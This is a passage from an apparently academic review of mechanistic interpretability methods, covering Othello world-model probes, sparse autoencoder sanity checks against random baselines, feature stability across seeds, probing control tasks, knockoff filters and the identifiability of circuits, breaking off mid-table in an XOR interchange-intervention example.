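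In forecasting tests by Christou and colleagues, greater accuracy sometimes came with less physical realism. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies cut the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063, but raised the drift in angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, from 0.45 to 0.61. Other results suggest that physical structure can help prediction. When the researchers trained the standard network to predict angular momentum as well as position, its average forecasting error over five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14. But angular momentum gave better forecasts than the control, a similar target that is not conserved, in only three of the five runs, so the benefit may not depend entirely on conservation.

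Kieval proposes that design choices based on theory give us some reason to trust what a network has learned. Limiting a network to two positions is such a choice, and it made the force easier to read. But Liu and colleagues chose two because Newton's equation needs only the current position and the previous one. In a domain whose laws nobody knows, researchers would have much less idea which limit to impose.

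### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that networks learn the structure of a domain comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The colours of the discs and the legal moves therefore depend on the whole course of the game.

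In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as A4, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one specific opening move, out of four possible.

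They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Small neural networks used as probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when the activations came from a network with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes work too if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Changing the labels raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%, so the first ones had failed because of how their labels described the board.

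To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until their probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In one set of 1,000 tests, which used altered boards that no legal game could produce, changing the activations reduced the average number of errors (missing or illegal moves) from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results on ordinary boards by adding a single vector for each square.

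This is strong evidence for the network claim that the activations encode the board and the predictions depend on that encoding. It also supports a domain claim, because the squares of the board are real parts of the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the network learned an internal model of both the board and the rules. The claim about the rules is stronger, and later work gives some reason to doubt it.

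### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how the network works out the board and the legal moves. One rule it identifies is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is often wrong, and later layers correct it. In Othello, there are 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make a move to a particular square legal. For about three quarters of them, the paper reports neurons in the middle and later layers that detect the arrangement almost perfectly. It tentatively concludes that the network has many independent rules of this kind and no compact algorithm, though it doesn't rule out that the network has both.

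Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this more systematically. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, using the board and the latest move as inputs. The tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, fewer than half. They also switched off the neurons for one arrangement of discs and checked positions where that arrangement made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different arrangement made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe something the network uses, but the effects are small enough that other mechanisms must contribute.

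Many local rules and one compact algorithm may not be real alternatives. A commenter on the original post points out that a short program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a processor did all the checks at once, they would look like a collection of unrelated rules. The network may have to work in parallel because it has only eight layers, whereas the obvious way of updating the board takes one step per move, up to sixty.

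The local rules are also consistent with the domain claim about the board, because a network can represent every square correctly and still work out the squares by a messy procedure. But the rules cast doubt on the claim that the network has learned the general principle that a move is legal if it traps a line of discs. Researchers could test this by training a network on games in which some arrangement never occurs near one corner. A network that has learned the general principle should still recognise the arrangement there, while one with a separate rule for each location probably wouldn't. The missing opening in Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question, because the same local arrangements come up in games that begin differently.

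### Where the predictions differ

A network might use the whole board to find legal moves, or it might track only as much of the board as it needs. These hypotheses predict different results in at least three experiments.

| Experiment | If the network uses the whole board | If it tracks only what it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one square in the activations | Moves fit the changed board | Moves often fit the original game | Moves fit the changed board (Li and colleagues) |
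| Find the layer at which the board and the moves become correct | Board is correct first | Moves are sometimes correct first | Moves are often correct first late in the game (Nanda and colleagues) |
| Fine-tune on a new task, then compare different boards that allow the same moves | The network separates them as well as any other boards | The network tends to treat them alike | It tends to treat them alike (Vafa and colleagues) |

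The results are mixed because the Othello network seems to predict some moves from the whole board and others from only part of it. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. They also found that changing its representation of the squares still changed the moves it predicted at that stage. They suggest that the network has several circuits, and that some of them need only part of the board once few squares are empty.

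The last row comes from a version of the inductive-bias probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when the network got squares wrong, its board often allowed exactly the right moves.

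Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. This can be compatible with the results from ordinary probes, because the two methods give the learner very different amounts of help. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes needed about 100,000 training examples and were trained only to find the board. Vafa and colleagues trained each copy of their network on 100 examples and left it free to learn whatever was easiest. A network may well represent the board and use it to choose moves, yet not rely on it first when learning something new.

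Some of Vafa and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They trained networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights, so its earlier training must have provided useful information about the board. On the inductive-bias probe, however, the transformer that started from random weights scored about the same on respecting the board and higher on distinguishing boards (0.84 compared with 0.62). A low score on the probe therefore does not prove that a network has no information about the proposed state.

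### When networks agree

If separately trained networks learn the same features, one explanation is that the features come from the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a general version of this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when some networks learn from images and others from text, and that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and text.

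Their main measure compares neighbours in a collection of captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network places nearest to it, and the ten whose captions a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average fraction that the two lists share. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance in a collection of 1,000 items, so this is clearly more than coincidence. Still, about five in six neighbours were different even at the highest scores, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

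Models trained on Othello agree much more closely. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and consider this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the earlier experiments with one network. The agreement makes it less likely that the board was peculiar to Li and colleagues' network. But all seven models are transformers trained on records of the same game.

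Agreement between networks supports a claim about the domain only if networks that had learned something else would probably have disagreed. Networks trained on the same task may all learn the same shortcut. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiments, networks with five different architectures, only one of them a transformer, all tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Such boards can differ in many squares and lead to different games, so an observer who trusted the agreement might have wrongly concluded that they were the same state of the game. The networks probably agree because they all learned to predict the next move.

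Shared training data can have the same effect. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello network on championship games instead of random ones, then measured which squares affected each network's predicted moves. The network trained on random games relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network also relied on many others. Both networks learned from legal games, and the difference came from which games they saw. Photographs and captions likewise depend on what people choose to photograph and mention, so similarities between vision and language networks could reflect those choices as well as the objects in the pictures.

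Architecture affected what the planetary networks represented. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of orbits, but those with a context of 100 positions represented ellipses most clearly, while those with a context of two represented force. If every laboratory had used long contexts, their networks might all have agreed on ellipses, and researchers would have learned nothing about gravity from that agreement. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee agreement, as the two skull networks in the previous section show.

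### From a mechanism to a scientific hypothesis

In all these experiments, researchers could compare the network with rules they already knew. Scientists who hope to discover something new can't do that. The inductive-bias probe doesn't remove this difficulty, because the experimenter has to propose a state before she can test for it. If the network fails the test, she learns that it doesn't favour that state, but not what it relies on instead.

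*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a finding about a network can still contribute to science. Researchers first have to establish the claim about the network by showing that the network uses the information in question, working out what each component does and how the components work together, and checking which parts of the account still hold when they retrain the network. The result is then a source of hypotheses about the domain, but not yet more than that, because the network may use representations and computations unlike the process that generated its data.

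The hypothesis should make predictions that scientists can test without the interpretability analysis and, where possible, without the network. Hu and colleagues suggest testing them with behavioural experiments, new datasets, interventions in the domain and specialised measurements. The cosmologists who counted peaks by steepness partly met this standard. Their count worked without the network, but they tested it only on simulated maps.

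Newton's evidence for gravity shows why a different kind of observation can be more useful than another accurate forecast. Ellipses and an inverse-square force both fit the orbits of planets, so measuring the same orbits again would hardly have helped to decide whether the force was real. But the Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so if the Earth's gravity also weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the stone's rate. Newton could check this against the Moon's motion and the fall of objects on Earth. Kepler's ellipses gave no prediction about stones. A scientist who found an unfamiliar force law in a network would need a test of this kind.

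## Do features that reconstruct activations belong to the network?

A researcher who wants to learn about a domain from a network's features first needs some assurance that the features belong to the network and aren't artifacts of the method that found them. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), much of the evidence has been that their dictionaries accurately reconstruct a network's activations from a few entries at a time. Several groups have tested how strong this evidence is, mostly by repeating the analysis with random numbers in place of values that training would normally set.

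### Why accurate reconstruction looked like evidence

The use of SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at once. If this is right, an activation x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one of the network's features and, for any given input, most of the strengths a are zero. An SAE tries to work out this sum from x alone. If z is the strength that the encoder gives a dictionary entry and d is the direction that the decoder stores for it, the usual training objective is the average of

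‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The sum after λ is the L1 penalty. Many newer SAEs drop it and limit the number of active entries instead. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

With enough directions to choose from, there are endless ways to write an activation as a sum. But an SAE limited to 20 of its several thousand entries at a time should make large errors if its directions are wrong, so a low error would suggest that the d's match the f's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call this an implicit premise of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

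The objective doesn't always determine a single dictionary, though, even when the reconstruction error is zero. Suppose a network represents dogs with a direction of length one, and every mention of a dog activates it with strength 3. At least three dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly with the same L1 penalty.

| Dictionary | Strengths for a pet dog | Strengths for a working dog | L1 cost |
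|---|---|---|---|
| One "dog" entry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two entries with the same direction | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| A "pet dog" entry and a "working dog" entry, with the same direction | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 3 |

Allowing only one active entry rules out the middle dictionary, but the last still does as well as the first. An interpreter could report that the network has either one or two concepts of a dog, depending on which solution training happened to reach.

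Sometimes the objective even favours the wrong dictionary. As with the coloured eggs and cubes, a large SAE can use fewer active entries by learning combinations of colour and shape. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a blue square. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1. Separate entries then have an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" entry points halfway between them and needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. This assumes that every dictionary direction has length one, which SAE training usually enforces because it could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the strengths, without changing the reconstruction. The L1 penalty therefore favours the combination even if the network represents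 colour and shape separately.

### Recovering features that researchers had planted

These examples don't show how often such failures occur. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries, to match the data. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the nearest dictionary entry.

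In the easier version, every feature was equally common. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare.

| | Equally common features | Common and rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | about 67% (all except TopK) | about 71% |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

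In the realistic version, the SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance while missing most of the features.

That explanation doesn't work for the easier version, in which all features are equally common. There, the BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its dictionary entries. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well with directions that are nearly all wrong.

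TopK's success shows that failure isn't inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active entries leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the limit has to be about right, and nobody knows what it should be for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 active entries and 23.4% when it kept 50. The planted features were also independent of each other, unlike those of real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK still did best, but the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest entry was only 0.64 when 20 entries were active.

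### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues needed a different test for real activations. They trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, along with three baselines that each keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting point:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can only adjust when each entry becomes active and how strongly.
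- The frozen encoder reverses this. Random numbers determine which inputs excite an entry, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine with the random starting direction at 0.8 or above (an angle of at most 37°).

They scored each dictionary on reconstruction and on three tests that researchers commonly use to argue that SAE features are meaningful. In the interpretability test, a language model describes an entry from the texts that activate it most, and another copy of the model uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts will activate the entry. In sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a concept such as positive sentiment from the single most relevant entry. In causal editing, the experimenter swaps entries between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, the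 model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

The paper's summary lists scores for the baselines and fully trained SAEs, respectively, of 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. These figures are correct but can mislead, because they use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved all three scores. The full results for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma are more mixed.

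| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five entries | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The dictionaries differ least when probed with one entry. The frozen decoder achieves nearly nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, which would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary explains this. Among 73,728 entries, some will correlate with sentiment by chance, and the test picks the best one.

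Trained SAEs have an advantage on the other measures. For each measure, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one across both models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing with one entry and in 20 for editing. With only three training runs per dictionary, these tests could easily miss a small difference. The word "match" in the paper's summary is therefore too strong as a general description, though the gaps are often much smaller than one would expect between a learned dictionary and a partly random one.

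The soft-frozen decoder, the baseline that comes closest overall, can still learn something about the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any of its directions being able to reach a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a direction can carry information about a feature without reaching it. If an entry starts in a random direction r, and f is a feature at right angles to r, the rule allows the entry to move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cut the editing score only to 0.68, but this still allowed a cosine of 0.31 with the feature. The baseline therefore shows that a dictionary can score well without closely matching the network's features, but not that it can do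 so without having learned anything about them.

All three baselines also learn from a trained network's activations, and at least half of each SAE can adapt to them. Some of the baselines' success may therefore reflect real structure in the network.

### What a failed metric implies

These results don't show that SAE features are unreal. As in the no-miracles argument, success is evidence that features are real only to the extent that unreal features would be less likely to achieve it. If partly random dictionaries do nearly as well, a good score leaves the odds that the features are real roughly unchanged, but it doesn't lower them.

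Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction, describing their findings as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and compare the results on each test. A large advantage over the baselines would then be better evidence of real features.

The planted-feature experiment supports a stronger conclusion, because Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features and most of the dictionaries were wrong. If language models have thousands of sparse, independent features, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, then these kinds of SAEs would probably miss many of the rare ones. This gives more reason to doubt that a dictionary is complete than to doubt its most common entries.

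### Features in untrained networks

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised everything in some versions, and everything except the learned vectors that represent each word in another.

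A language model then wrote descriptions of the dictionary entries and used them to judge which marked words in a text had activated each entry. In the larger models, descriptions often scored about as well for entries from random networks as for entries from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

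This noise test helps explain the result. Language is already sparse, since any sentence contains only a few of the possible words. If the vectors entering a network have the form x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse strengths z, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps left activations at least as sparse as before. They don't claim to know how much this contributes to the main result.

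In a random network, an entry that responds to the word "Tuesday" reflects real information in the activations about which word went in. The modest claim that the network's activations carry this information would be true, but it would be false to say that the network learned to represent Tuesdays or does anything useful with them. A good description of an entry is evidence for the modest claim, while interpreters usually want to establish the stronger one.

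Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random networks differ in how widely each entry's activity is spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if entries there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, and most entries responded to one word or a handful. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones, and they cite work on chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks. A useful position in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces, doesn't correspond to a single input symbol, so a random network has less to pass on.

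### Different runs and different sizes

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same network should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired entries across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries had 131,000 entries each and shared only 30% of them. For Pythia 160M, they had about 33,000 each and shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

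Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the closest entry in the other dictionary was about 0.1. An interpreter who had used the other seed would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

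The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older L1 penalty than with large TopK dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that in SAEs with only 15 entries, 93.3% of the entries matched across seeds. This is more reassuring for someone who wants a short list of broad categories than for someone searching a large dictionary for one dangerous feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

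The best reply to Paulo and Belrose is that the entries that disappear matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of them. Most entries reappeared either almost always or almost never, so the researchers could compare a stable group with an unstable one.

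They then removed entries from the dictionary and fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable entries for every stable one because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the stable entries still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's prediction of the next word much more. Language models described 39% of the unstable entries, but only 11% of the stable ones, in terms of substrings (fragments of words). Stable entries more often corresponded to phrases and grammatical roles.

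The individual directions of the unstable entries changed from seed to seed, but the space they spanned stayed much the same, so these entries also weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same region of activation space in a different way. An artificial example supports this: the SAEs recovered the space containing the planted features but not the features themselves. This is a milder form of the rotated autoencoder's ambiguity, and the remedy is the one that identifiability research proposes, to make claims about the space rather than about each direction in it. However, by one measure, the unstable entries occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two small spaces would be.

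Researchers can also use stability to build better dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionaries were more stable and explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

But an entry can recur in every run and still misdescribe the network. If the L1 penalty favours "blue square" over separate entries for "blue" and "square", it does so for every seed. Leask and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. They asked whether SAEs find canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones.

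To test completeness, they added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If an entry duplicated something in the smaller dictionary, reconstruction got worse, because the SAE now counted the same information twice. Many entries improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing something. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768.

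Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary to test whether its entries could be broken down. The second SAE rebuilt an "Einstein" entry from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled entries in smaller SAEs that they had trained directly on the network.

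This is good evidence that larger dictionaries contain combinations, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the network's real units. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction remained unexplained. Because it was also an SAE, the parts it found may depend on its dictionary size and its bias toward sparse solutions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

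### From control tasks to statistical tests

Researchers who used probes had faced a similar problem earlier. A probe might find a property in a network's activations, or it might be flexible enough to learn the task itself. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy at labelling words by part of speech with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels used in the real task and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. They called the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

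| Probe on the language model ELMo | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have nearly the same accuracy. But the neural network probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

The results of a control task depend on the assumptions used to interpret them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other experiments had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due entirely to the probe. Later researchers have adapted the control to test particular alternative explanations. For example, *Chain-of-Thought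 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a probe can tell useful internal states from useless ones. Since earlier states tend to be more useful, a probe could succeed by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

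*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this practice into a general proposal. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to their emotions. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed the test by chance. The paper reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Some components of its activations correlate with whether a review is positive, though a standard correction would probably remove these correlations. A probe also predicts sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because random activations do preserve information about the words.

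The proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure its errors. They would also report how uncertain the estimate is and compare it with an explicit alternative. For SAEs, the obvious alternative is a network with random weights. Other alternatives include randomising a single block of layers, which tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using a checkpoint from early in training, which tests whether it depends on the later stages. Such comparisons are much easier for networks than for brains, because researchers can't randomise a person's neurons.

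This would deal well with luck and with cases where a measurement doesn't support the claim a researcher draws from it. It would help less when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which is the deeper problem according to the paper. In the dog example, all three dictionaries describe a trained network and could easily beat a random one. To choose between them, a researcher has to restrict the explanations she allows or test the network further, for instance with targeted interventions, which have problems of their own.

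### Knockoffs

The problem in the salmon study is severe for SAEs because their dictionaries are so large. If a researcher checks 32,000 entries for a correlation with sentiment and accepts any correlation strong enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time, she can expect about 1,600 hits even if no entry is related to sentiment. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings.

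The method creates a decoy, or knockoff, for each entry. The decoys have the same correlations with each other and with the other entries as the originals do, but they add no information about the label. The researcher fits one model that predicts the label from all the entries and decoys together, and calculates for each entry j

Wⱼ = |weight of the entry| − |weight of its decoy|.

A large positive W suggests that the entry is informative. An uninformative entry is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of entries at or below −t gives an estimate of how many uninformative ones lie at or above t. The researcher picks the smallest threshold t for which

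(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the false discovery rate she is willing to accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of its 32,768 entries. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 entries passed. At most 11 entries can have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because the formula then gives (1 + 11)/129, or about 0.093, and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

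This method improves on picking out entries that look relevant, but the paper's title overstates what it shows. "Real" here means that an entry helps to predict whether a review is positive. That doesn't establish that Pythia uses the entry, or that the entry is one of Pythia's own units. The 383 rejected entries may also not be the "noise or spurious correlations" that Enkhbayar suggests they are. An entry for legal language could be important to Pythia and useless for classifying film reviews. Two duplicate entries can also both be rejected, since neither improves the prediction once the other is included.

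The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't ensure that at most 10% of these particular 129 entries are false. It also relies on a good model of how the entries' activity is distributed. Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for activity that is never negative and often zero.

### Uses that don't require the right features

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four things people may want from an SAE: that it recovers the true features, that its entries have accurate descriptions, that those entries take part in the model's own computation, and that they are useful for some task. An SAE can be useful without meeting the other three goals. For example, LangSAE uses dictionary entries to remove information about language from text embeddings, which helps a search engine match documents by meaning across languages. If the search results improve, it doesn't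 matter whether an SAE trained from another seed would have divided the same information among different entries.

The usefulness of SAEs must still be judged against simpler methods, however, and these often do better. On a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a method that averages the ordinary activations for each language and takes the difference scored 84.5. The same method applied to SAE entries scored 42.3, though it was applied at a different layer, which may explain part of the gap. Some studies found that classifiers built on SAE entries did better than those built on raw activations, but the advantage shrank when other researchers used a better classifier on the raw activations. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found.

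Researchers have used steering both to apply SAE features and to check them. Researchers at Anthropic turned features up and down to see whether the model's output changed as expected from the features' descriptions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of work with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, so the basic results don't depend on Anthropic's own models. But the effects varied with the layer, the strength of the steering and the context, and they had trouble telling features with similar themes apart. The coffee feature in their title also suggests caution, because a description can fit most of the texts that activate a feature and still miss that the feature responds to a word that merely begins with the same letters.

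## How many circuits and algorithms fit one network?

Even a correct list of a network's features would not show how the network combines them. To explain that, an interpreter has to propose an algorithm and say which parts of the network carry out its steps. In a very small network, researchers can check every proposal of a given kind and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks with a handful of neurons, and often found that thousands of explanations passed for a single network.

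### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two search strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network, then work out what its neurons do. In "what-then-where", they write down an algorithm that would do the task, then look for parts of the network that could represent its variables.

Circuit error evaluates the first step of where-then-what. It is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full network. A circuit with zero error is called "perfect".

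For the second step, the interpreter needs a mapping that translates each neuron's activation into the value of a variable in the algorithm (for example, anything above 0.5 might count as 1). The mapping is consistent if she always gets the same values whether she runs the network for one step and then translates the result, or translates first and then runs the algorithm for one step.

What-then-where relies on interchange interventions. The experimenter picks two inputs, a base and a source. She runs the network on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. Then she runs the network on the base, substituting the recorded activations. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the outputs agree.

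### One interchange intervention

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. At least two different formulas compute it:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same output on all four inputs, so we can't tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. We can with an interchange intervention, provided both formulas are used to interpret the same neuron. Suppose one interpreter thinks a neuron holds "not (A and B)" from the first formula, and another thinks it holds "A and not B" from the second. The base input is (0,0) and the source input is (1,0).

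| | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| What the neuron supposedly holds | not (A and B) | A and not B |
| Its value on the source (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| The other half of the formula on the base (0,0) | A or B = 0 | B and not A = 0 |
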